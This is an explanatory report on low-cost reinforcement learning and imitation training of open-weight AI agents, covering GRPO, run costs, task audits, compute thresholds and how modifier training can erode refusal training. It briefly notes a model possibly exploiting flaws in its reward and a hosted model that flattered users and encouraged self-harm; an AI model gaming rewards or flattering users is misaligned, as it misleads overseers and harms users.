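# Cheap reinforcement learning for AI agents: who can now train them, what happens to their safeguards, and whether compute thresholds still work

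## How an open model becomes a custom agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool, such as a terminal, web browser or code editor, reads the result and picks the next call, until it submits an answer. Companies sell agents as a service, but anyone with suitable hardware can also make one by downloading a published model and training it further on tasks they choose. A common method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. When the tasks take many steps and involve tools, researchers call this agentic RL.

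Agentic RL matters for AI policy mainly because it costs far less than building a model. It also changes the same model that carries the original developer's safety training, and it requires little computation, the measure some laws use to decide which models to regulate.

### What the modifier downloads

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Given some text, the model uses them to calculate the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar, programming languages and chemistry this way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*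 (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, and that developers find it hard to remove later.

Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model. The developer fine-tunes the model before release so that it follows instructions and uses tools. Another person or firm, called a modifier, can then fine-tune it further.

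Developing a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting model can be stored in a file, and when the developer lets the public download that file, the model has open weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one such release, in which the larger model has 117 billion parameters. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s, a type of data-centre chip, which is equivalent to running a single chip for about 240 years. The file takes up about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

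Anyone who downloads that file gets everything the 2.1 million hours produced without paying for them. In this case that includes agent skills, since OpenAI had already trained the model to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that other developers define. Downloaders who want a custom agent pay only to turn the released model into that agent.

### One step of agentic RL

Reinforcement learning on language models began with single answers: one prompt, one response, one score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, define the agentic kind by contrast with this. At each step t the agent sees only part of the state s of its surroundings (the files it has opened, say, but not the rest of the disk). It takes an action a, which may be text or a tool call, and a tool call can change the surroundings. Training then looks for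 weights that maximise the expected total reward over the whole sequence,

J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where R is the reward at a step and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. In many coding tasks every R is zero except the last.

For example, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives a copy of the software and a written description of the problem. It makes eight separate attempts, or rollouts, each with up to 80 tool calls to search the code, open and edit files, and run code. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Each attempt ends in a patch, a set of changes to the code.

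A program then applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has never seen. If the tests for the requested change pass and nothing that worked before has broken, the attempt earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0. Researchers call this a verifiable reward because a program can check the work without human judgment. The training software then updates the weights, and the cycle repeats with the new model. Each step of the experiment covered 16 tasks, for a total of 128 rollouts, and a full run had 80 steps.

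Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training run on coding tasks in which the median attempt was 29,000 tokens long and one in a hundred exceeded 108,000. The run used three machines to generate attempts and one to update the weights.

### How the scores become an update

The update needs a standard of comparison, because a reward of 1 means little on a task the model always solves. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, gets its standard from a separate value model, typically about as large as the model in training, which estimates how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. The advantage A of attempt i, with reward rᵢ, is

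Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two passing attempts are 0.75 above the mean, and the six failures are 0.25 below it. Dividing by the group size, as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives a standard deviation of the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, or 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58, and the advantages across the group add up to zero.

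| Attempts that pass, of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no update | – |

The algorithm then raises the probability of each token the model produced in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A cap limits how much a single update can gain by shifting any one token's probability, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually the model before RL. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless file search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. The edit gets more credit than the search only on average, over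 many rollouts.

In the top and bottom rows of the table, all eight attempts fail or all eight pass. Every reward then equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and the modifier has used computing time on a task from which the model learns nothing. Zhang and colleagues counted 3,840 groups over three runs on the original SWE-Gym tasks, and only 2,365 had mixed results that the model could learn from. About a fifth of the groups had failed throughout, which leaves some 18% that had passed throughout.

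This method teaches a model little about tasks it almost never solves, because it learns from groups of attempts with mixed results. If the model solves a task with probability p on each try, a group of eight has mixed results with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 90% for p = 0.25, under 8% for p = 0.01, and zero for a task the model cannot solve. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports the same pattern in practice: the hardest tasks contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, against 5.26 for the easy ones. NVIDIA's guide *Mastering Agentic Techniques* recommends RL where the model already succeeds sometimes but not reliably. Someone modifying an open model therefore depends on the original developer both for the knowledge in the weights and for the occasional early successes that RL needs.

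A GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO recurs in recent work. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies the advantages by 3.0 in a group that splits seven to one but only by 2.0 in an even split, so lopsided groups count for more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a difficulty bias. Dr. GRPO keeps the reward minus the mean and skips the division, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. It also corrects a flaw that penalized long wrong answers too lightly. With two passes in eight, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. The SWE-Gym experiment used this version.

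An automated test can reject correct solutions. One SWE-Gym task required a warning that a certain way of passing data to the pandas software library was being phased out, but didn't specify the wording. The hidden test accepted only the exact sentence written by the library's maintainers. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the official sentence passed. Four of the others failed on the wording alone, so the training update favoured guessing the phrase. Such tasks are common. Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of sampled tasks that the model never solved before training had a test that rejects correct solutions, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Even when training is cheap, somebody has to check the tasks.

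### Imitation, and training fewer numbers

The main alternative to RL is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which works like pre-training on a small, chosen set of texts. The modifier collects records of an agent doing the job well, often from a stronger model, and trains the model to predict them token by token. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, built a coding agent with 32 billion parameters this way, without RL. They describe the trade-off for a small team. SFT doesn't need the sandboxes and coordinating software that RL does, but the trained model seldom becomes much better than the model that produced the records. RL doesn't have this limit because the model learns from its own attempts, but a model that starts out too weak will mostly fail. Modifiers can also combine the two, using SFT first to teach the format of tool calls and then RL to make the model succeed more consistently.

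SFT and RL also differ in how much information they give the model. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, roughly estimates that each token of an SFT example carries some information, while a whole RL attempt, however long, provides only about one bit, which indicates whether the attempt was better or worse than its group. One of the company's RL runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so it provided about 320,000 bits, which is tiny compared with a model's billions of weights.

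If training adds so little, a developer need not adjust every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft devised low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For each large matrix of weights W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA. In GPT-3, a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 holds 151 million numbers, while two thin matrices of rank 4 hold 98,304. LoRA reduced memory use during training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Thinking Machines found that in RL on mathematics problems, LoRA learned as well as training all the weights, even at rank 1, the lowest possible. Those problems had single answers and no long chains of tool calls, so the result only suggests that LoRA would do as well for agents, but the argument about bits also applies to a long coding attempt that ends in one pass or fail.

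### Safeguards in the weights and on the server

Before release, most large developers train their models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. This refusal training is a form of fine-tuning that changes the model's weights, so the downloaded model includes its effects. A modifier's training changes those same weights, and the GRPO reward doesn't depend on refusals unless the modifier includes them. A coding agent, for example, gets a reward of 1 for passing tests. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy limits all changes, including changes to refusals, but the modifier decides how strong to make it.

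Other protections depend on the company running the model on its own servers. There it can screen requests and answers with separate filter programs, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. When someone runs the weights on their own hardware, the company receives no requests to screen. A developer can publish its filters along with the model, but Casper and colleagues note that users can easily switch them off. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that after release it cannot add protections or revoke access, and that businesses building on gpt-oss may have to recreate the safeguards that come with its hosted products.

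Developers cannot recall an open model once they release it, and this matters as much as the loss of filters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for users who have their own copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

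### Counting compute

Legislators who want to single out the most capable models need a measure that developers can calculate without waiting for test results. Several have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second; if OpenAI's chips sustained 40% of that rate, 2.1 million hours come to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists "initial filter" among the functions of such a threshold, meaning that it picks out models that deserve a closer look and leaves other methods to determine how dangerous they are. This filter assumes that capability comes mostly from large training runs. Fine-tuning weakens that assumption because it adds so little compute. The SWE-Gym runs took at most 401 chip-hours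 each. They used different chips and a much smaller model than OpenAI's, but even a rough comparison puts their compute thousands of times lower.

Three questions remain. How much does a useful training run cost, and who can afford one? How much of a model's refusal behaviour survives the training, whether or not the person modifying it wants to keep it? Do laws based on training compute still cover the models and people their drafters had in mind?

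## What one training run costs

Zhang and colleagues give enough detail about their SWE-Gym experiment to estimate the cost of a run. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on one machine with eight AMD MI355X chips, for 80 steps of 128 attempts each, or 10,240 attempts in a full run. Each run took 168 to 401 chip-hours, or 21 to 50 hours of real time.

Half of the twelve authors work at AMD, which makes the chips, so the team may not have paid to rent them, but most people who modify a model would. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 cloud providers post. In November 2026, the median for the newest generation of chips was $5.45 per chip-hour. That group doesn't include the MI355X, but the chips in it are of similar age. Oracle lists the MI355X at $8.60 an hour.

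| | Shortest run | Longest run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours | 168 | 401 |
| Time on eight chips | 21 hours | 50 hours |
| Cost at $5.45 an hour | $916 | $2,185 |
| Cost at $8.60 an hour | $1,445 | $3,449 |

The chips for one run therefore cost roughly $900 to $3,500, and a single attempt, with up to 80 tool calls, costs between 9 and 34 cents. University groups, small companies and many individuals can afford a run.

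Chip-hours also convert into FLOP, the unit of the legal compute thresholds. AMD gives the MI355X a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. At peak speed throughout, the longest run would have come to

401 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so using them throughout the run would raise the ceiling from 3.6 × 10²¹ to 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. The true figure is almost certainly much lower, because chips in RL spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory, for slow attempts to finish and for tests to run. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses two operations per parameter for each token it generates and six for each token it trains on. If all 10,240 attempts had reached their limit of 128,000 tokens, a model with nine billion parameters would have needed 8 × (9 × 10⁹) × 128,000 × 10,240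 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. This estimate leaves out some work, such as the extra arithmetic that long texts require, but it is nearly 40 times below the lower ceiling. That ceiling is about 800 times below the estimate of 3 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b.

### What the bill leaves out

The chip-hours cover only training. Before training, Zhang and colleagues had the downloaded model try each candidate task eight times to measure how difficult the task was. After they excluded the tasks the model always solved, the pool for their unaudited training set held 1,413 tasks, so this step took at least 11,304 attempts, more than a training run. The model never solved 54% of the tasks in that pool. A run that drew tasks from it at random would have spent much of its time on groups of attempts that all failed, from which the model learns nothing, so the researchers limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the training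 set.

Testing adds another 6,064 attempts per run. The researchers tested the model after every ten steps, with 400 attempts each time, and then ran the best version on two larger benchmarks. Someone who only wants a working agent could skip the final benchmarks but not the regular tests, because the last version often wasn't the best one.

Results also vary by chance, so one run may not be enough. The three runs on the original SWE-Gym tasks differed only in their random seed but gained 0.9, 3.0 and 5.1 percentage points on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues did nine runs on their three main sets of tasks. At the median price, those nine runs would cost at most about $20,000.

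Failed runs also cost money. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, had many of them when training several larger open models on coding tasks. Each attempt at a task needs at least one sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent can run commands without damaging anything else. When they tried to run 960 attempts at once, they exceeded their account limits with the sandbox provider. Some sandboxes failed to start, and others took an hour to start. In another setup, sandbox errors usually appeared late in a run, after they had spent most of the money.

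Hosted services take over part of this risk. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* sets a price of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, a model whose weights OpenAI has not released. In one of the guide's examples, the system crashes after three hours and the customer pays only for the two hours of work that OpenAI could save. OpenAI also checks the customer's data before training and runs safety evaluations on the result for free. Eight rented chips cost less than half as much per hour at the median price, but the modifier then pays for work lost in crashes, and nobody else checks the data or the finished model.

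Salaries probably exceed all the costs described so far. In the United States, a month of one software engineer's time costs more than the chips for the longest run, even at Oracle's price.

Larger models also need far more hardware. Chen and colleagues used 256 H200 chips for Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. The chips would cost almost $10,000 a day at $1.60 an hour each, Sarı's median for a group of slightly older chips that includes the H200. Much of that capacity was wasted. Some attempts took far longer than others, so the system started more than it needed and threw away 60% of them. The 64 chips that updated the weights were idle 30% of the time and ran at about a tenth of their peak speed. Training a model with nine billion parameters costs a few thousand dollars, but a modifier should expect to pay many times more to train one of the largest open models.

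### Checking the tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiment to find out how much bad tasks matter. In the original training set, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejects correct solutions. They found these tests using two commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each read every check in the tests and judged whether it could reject a correct solution. If either suspected a problem, an agent wrote a solution that followed the task description but differed in the suspect detail, and ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks checked this way, 1,091 had at least one test that rejected a reasonable solution.

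These verdicts depend on language models' opinions of what is reasonable, so two of the researchers examined 45 of the suspect checks without knowing the verdicts. Both agreed with the models on 33. Repairing a task gives better evidence. One task required an error message with an exact wording that the description never mentioned, and the downloaded model failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added one sentence with the wording, it succeeded in seven of eight.

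They then trained the same model on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. They tested the trained models on 397 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues, and on 638 from SWE-bench Pro, which includes other programming languages and allows longer attempts. Neither benchmark shares any software project with the training tasks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain in points |
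| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (model as downloaded) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Original, minus those never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited, with stricter tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

The model scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro when trained on audited tasks than when trained on the original ones. A run on audited tasks raised the downloaded model's score by 3.9 points on average, while a run on the original tasks raised it by only 1.4 and didn't improve its score on SWE-bench Pro.

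Dropping every task that the model never solves didn't work as a substitute for an audit, though it would be much cheaper. Those tasks waste computing time but barely affect the model. The harm comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves. These supplied about a fifth of the groups the model learned from, whether or not the researchers dropped the tasks it never solved.

On the 100 problems the researchers used for regular testing, training on the original tasks raised the model's score from 46.8% to 52.5% after 30 steps, but further training lowered it to 48.0% by step 80. When trained on audited tasks, the model finished at 53.0%. A modifier who doubled the chip budget but kept the faulty tasks might have got a worse agent.

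I would be wrong to treat 2.4 and 2.7 as precise.

Each set had only three runs, and on each benchmark the best run on the original tasks beat the worst run on the audited ones. The two sets separate cleanly only when scores are averaged over both benchmarks. The audit removed faulty tasks and also added sound ones in their place, including hard tasks that the model could learn to solve, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more. It covers only one small model and one source of tasks.

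Still, the comparison favours spending on tasks before chips. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in fees for the commercial models, or about $2,600 for 2,001 tasks. That is more than the chips for the longest run cost at the median price, but it is a one-off cost. Zhang and colleagues published 1,087 audited tasks, which other teams can download for free. A cheaper audit may also be possible, because a single reading by one of the two models, without running any code, agreed with the final verdict on 91% to 95% of tasks. Nobody has yet tested whether this level of agreement is good enough for training.

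But free tasks become less useful as models improve. Qwen3.5-9B already solved 379 of the 1,087 audited tasks on all eight attempts, so it had nothing to learn from them. Chen and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale when they trained GLM-5, a much bigger open model, on 256 chips. On average, 55% of the problems had no failed attempts, and the model's average reward stayed flat. Better open models need harder tasks, which somebody also has to build and check.

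### Are runs getting cheaper?

Renting chips has become more expensive. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and providers had no chips left to rent at short notice. IntuitionLabs found that one cloud provider raised its hourly list price for an H100 from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October 2026.

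In Sarı's index, the median price of the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while that of the oldest fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips on offer changed over that period, so part of the increase reflects faster chips rather than a higher price for the same work. The lower price of old chips benefits people who can wait.

The server rental market may be turning. Brokers told The Information about AI startups that seem to have rented more servers than they need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). The price of using a finished model is a poor guide to the price of training one, because token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during 2026, as Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*.

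Better algorithms can reduce the chip-hours a run needs. The clearest example is *PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley. In ordinary agentic RL, the model works through the whole task on every attempt. PivotRL starts from records of an expert agent doing the task, puts the model partway through one, and has it propose the next action several times. A program, or in some cases another language model, then checks whether each action is acceptable. An action can be acceptable without matching the expert's.

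The saving depends on choosing the right points. At 71% of randomly chosen points, the model's proposals were all acceptable or all unacceptable, so GRPO had nothing to compare. PivotRL tests the points in advance and keeps only those with mixed results and a fairly low success rate. On coding tasks, it reached the same accuracy as ordinary RL with about a quarter as many model turns, and did so about 5.5 times faster on the same number of machines. If the longest SWE-Gym run could be sped up as much, its chips would cost around $400 instead of $2,185.

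That figure is optimistic, because the count of turns covers training but not the preliminary testing of points, and someone has to supply the expert records. A team that has such records can also train the model to imitate them, which takes less computing. On SWE-bench Verified, imitation on the same records raised the model's score from 19.1% to 37.4%, compared with 32.7% for PivotRL.

But imitation weakened some of the model's other skills. Across eight benchmarks unrelated to the training, scores fell by an average of 9.8 points after imitation and rose by 0.2 after PivotRL. In the worst case, training the model to imitate an agent that used a computer terminal cut the model's score on a mathematics competition from 86% to 22%. This may not matter to a team that needs a narrow coding tool, but a team that wants a general assistant would have to restore the lost skills.

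The biggest savings come from starting with a better model. PivotRL started with a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that uses about three billion parameters per token and solved 19.1% of SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.5-9B, which the same developer released in February 2026, solved 57.2% before Zhang and colleagues trained it. The two groups used different agent software and slightly different sets of problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the better starting model, which cost the modifiers nothing, scored 38 points higher, about twice the largest gain that training brought either model on that benchmark.

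The cost of running models is also falling, which matters for RL because training generates so many attempts. The research group Epoch AI very roughly estimates in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

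Shared software has also reduced the engineering work. Chen and colleagues describe how the release of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, led programmers to try to reproduce its training. A free package called OpenRLHF strongly influenced the software that followed, and several of its maintainers went on to build popular packages of their own. This made RL research feasible for universities, but it still isn't easy. Chen and colleagues lost a lot of time to installation problems and had to work out some features by trial and error.

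Agentic RL is getting cheaper in the sense that an agent of a given quality costs less each year, mainly because developers keep giving away better models. There is much less evidence that improving on the best downloadable model has become cheaper. That still takes chips, which now cost more to rent, and new tasks that the model can't already solve.

### What leading developers spend

Leading developers use RL on a much larger scale, though they reveal little about how much they spend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that performance rises with the logarithm of training time in RL, as it did in pre-training. If so, each equal improvement requires several times as much computing as the one before. According to Epoch AI, RL was still a small part of OpenAI's total training cost when it developed its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. But one per cent of a $300 million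 budget, for example, would be $3 million, enough to pay for the chips in more than a thousand SWE-Gym runs.

NVIDIA's results give some idea of what larger efforts can achieve. The company trained its open model Nemotron-3-Super with PivotRL and other kinds of RL, and during that stage the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 12.9% to 61.3%. The best set of SWE-Gym runs added about five points on the same benchmark, but started from a much stronger model.

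Whether all this RL is good value is disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two graphs of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1. When the model used 100 times more compute to answer each question, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more compute for RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore gave roughly half the improvement for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord concluded that a developer would need about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute per question.

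Epoch AI agrees that longer answers often give better value than more RL, but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axis of its graphs, which contain only a few points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same increase in computing, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. These are good reasons to doubt the exact number but not the logarithmic pattern, which matters more for small teams.

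When a modifier downloads a model that has already had extensive RL, spending another few thousand dollars on the same kind of training adds very little to what the developer spent, so it should improve the model only slightly. Training can help more on tasks that the developer neglected. PivotRL's results fit this. The downloaded model solved 5.4% of a set of terminal tasks before the training and 20.0% after. For a small team, the choice of task may matter more than the size of the budget.

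## What agents trained by small teams can do

In January 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released SERA, a coding agent. Shen and colleagues built it with 32 chips and a team of one researcher, two engineers and two advisors. They thought RL would be too difficult for a team that small, so they instead trained the open model Qwen3-32B to imitate a stronger model. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 49.5%.

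The agent got that score with a limit of 32,000 tokens on everything it read and wrote during a task. With a 64,000-token limit, it solved 54.2%.

### Learning without tests

Researchers often produce records for a model to imitate by planting a bug in a program, asking a strong model to fix it, and running the program's tests to see whether the fix worked. This takes a lot of preparation, and much software has too few tests for it. Shen and colleagues found a way to produce the records without tests.

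The stronger model, the teacher, runs twice. For the first run, a script picks a function from one of 121 codebases and a type of bug from a list of 51. It tells the teacher that there is a bug of that type related to the function, without checking whether the bug exists. The teacher looks for something to fix and often ends up tidying the code or improving its documentation. It then describes the change in a request like those that programmers send each other.

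In the second run, the teacher sees only this request and tries to make the same change again. A program compares the two patches:

r = lines of the first patch that the second patch reproduces / all lines of the first patch.

If the first patch has ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, r is 0.6. The researchers can then keep only the records with a high r.

Models trained without the filter, on records with no minimum r, did about as well as models trained only on perfect matches, so the researchers trained their best agent on 25,224 unchecked records. But they compared few runs, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066), so checking may still help a little.

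This result differs from the SWE-Gym audit, in which faulty tests made training less effective, because imitation and RL learn from different things. A model that imitates learns from every step of the record, so even an attempt that ends in the wrong patch can show it how to search a codebase and edit a file. In RL the model learns from the score, and a wrong score rewards a bad patch or penalizes a good one. Shen and colleagues suspect that correct examples will matter more once a model has mastered the basic skills, but they couldn't test this at their scale.

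The teacher's written reasoning mattered far more than the filter. A model trained on 4,200 records that included the reasoning scored 41.0%. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and left only the tool calls, the score fell to 23.0%, slightly below the untrained model's. Companies that sell closed models often hide this reasoning, which makes those models worse teachers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open model GLM-4.5-Air perform about equally well on the benchmark, but with similar numbers of records, the model trained on Claude's scored 30.0% and the model trained on GLM's scored 38.5%. Small teams therefore depend on open models both as the models they train and as the teachers those models imitate.

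### What $2,000 buys

Shen and colleagues estimate that matching DeepSWE, an RL-trained agent that scored 42.2%, costs about $2,000 with SERA, or 40 chip-days at $2 per chip-hour. This covers both producing the records and training on them. Their best agent cost more. They estimate that matching Devstral-Small-2, an open model that scored 50.0%, costs $9,000, which is a better guide to the price of a 49.5% score.

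Their results with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher show how quickly the returns diminish:

| Training records | Cost | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 24.4% |
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% |
| 1,500 | $280 | 38.9% |
| 3,000 | $560 | 39.7% |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% |

The first $75 of training raised the score by nine points, while increasing the spending from $1,382 to $2,987 added less than three. These costs exclude the research behind the method, for which the team tested 78 settings with three runs each.

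Shen and colleagues calculate that SERA, which is trained by imitation, is 26 times cheaper than RL. They compare it with SkyRL-Agent, which other researchers trained with RL from the same Qwen3-32B model. SkyRL-Agent took 4,601 hours on H100 chips to train, at a cost of $9,202, and scored 39.4%. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to their own results and estimated that SERA would reach that score for $352. The cheapest setting in their table that actually reached it cost $560, which makes SERA about 16 times cheaper. Compared with DeepSWE, SERA is just under ten times cheaper.

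The comparison also leaves out the cost of the teacher. SkyRL-Agent improved through its own attempts, while SERA copied a model that another company had already paid to train. A small team doesn't have to pay for that training because the company published its model, but the teacher limits what the team can achieve. The student of GLM-4.5-Air scored 46.6%, while its teacher scored 50.5%. The student of the larger GLM-4.6 scored 49.5%, while its teacher scored 60.8%. Small teams can usually find a stronger model to copy, but Shen and colleagues accept that developers of the very best models cannot, and so may need RL.

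SERA lets more people make a useful agent. They don't need to build tests or run an RL system, and they don't need to produce their own records because Shen and colleagues published more than 200,000.

### Training on one codebase

A company might want an agent that knows its own software. To simulate this, Shen and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of three public projects that together supply most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent learned from 8,000 records of the teacher working on its project, at a cost of about $1,300.

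| Project | Specialized agent, 32,000 tokens | Teacher, 32,000 tokens | Specialized agent, 64,000 tokens | Teacher, 64,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Django | 52.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| Sympy | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Sphinx | 37.1% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

With a smaller token limit, the specialized agents roughly matched a teacher more than three times their size on two of the three projects, but the teacher won on all three when the limit was larger. The researchers trained their agents only on records of up to 32,000 tokens, which probably explains part of the gap. They have low confidence that the agents match the teacher, because the difference is close to the normal variation between runs.

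There is better evidence that training on records from the right project helps. On Django, the specialized agent scored 52.2%, compared with 45.6% for a model trained on 10,000 general records. But Django is public, so its code was probably in Qwen3-32B's pre-training data. The training records also came from versions of Django spanning the same years as the test problems, so later versions may have contained fixes for some of those problems. Nobody has tested SERA on a company's private code, which would be harder.

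### Small agents trained with RL

Four experiments give an idea of what RL can add. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to handle customer service for an online shop. *Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang et al., 2026), from Alibaba, trained Qwen3-8B on customer service and other tasks that require calling functions. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to hand parts of a problem to other AI models. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang et al., 2026) trained a larger model to write code.

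| Experiment | Model before training | Test | Before | After | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SENTINEL | Qwen3-4B | Retail customer service | 66.4% | 74.9% | 74.3% after imitation alone |
| AgenticQwen | Qwen3-8B | Average of seven sets of tool-using tasks | 23.8% | 47.4% | 52.0% for Qwen3-235B |
| ToolOrchestra | Qwen3-8B | Humanity's Last Exam, with other models as tools | 30.6% | 37.1% | 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code tools |
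| LEGO-RL | Qwen3.5-35B | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 70.4% | 67.4% for the next Qwen model, untrained |

Most of these researchers work at large companies with an interest in the results. Alibaba develops Qwen. NVIDIA, which employs most of the ToolOrchestra team, and Huawei, which employs most of the LEGO-RL team, both sell AI chips. But ToolOrchestra used only 16 chips and SENTINEL 64, few enough for a university group to rent for a short time.

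**SENTINEL** adapts the tasks to the agent's mistakes. A language model looks for patterns in the failed attempts, and new tasks target those patterns. For example, an agent that keeps returning the wrong item gets orders with several similar products. RL on an ordinary set of tasks raised the score from 66.4% to 69.0%, while the targeted tasks raised it to 74.9%.

Imitation of 2,872 records did almost as well, at 74.3%. When Wang and colleagues then added RL on ordinary tasks, the score fell to 68.1%. They suggest that the model may have started repeating the same tool calls or exploiting flaws in the reward. Targeted RL, which used carefully chosen tasks, raised the score to 78.1%, 3.8 points above imitation alone. Some of that gain could be chance, since there is only one figure for each method.

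**AgenticQwen** almost doubled its score. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, wrote most of the training tasks, simulated the customers and tools, and graded the results. In one task, a coach asks the agent to nominate a player for a team and says the school has confirmed the player is eligible, but the records show the player's grades are too low. To earn the full reward, the agent has to check the records and refuse the nomination, but still make a harmless change to the player's profile that the coach also asked for.

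After three rounds of training, Qwen3-8B came close to the model that had trained it, and the gains were getting smaller. It was still well behind on tasks with long texts, scoring 40.5% against the other model's 54.0%.

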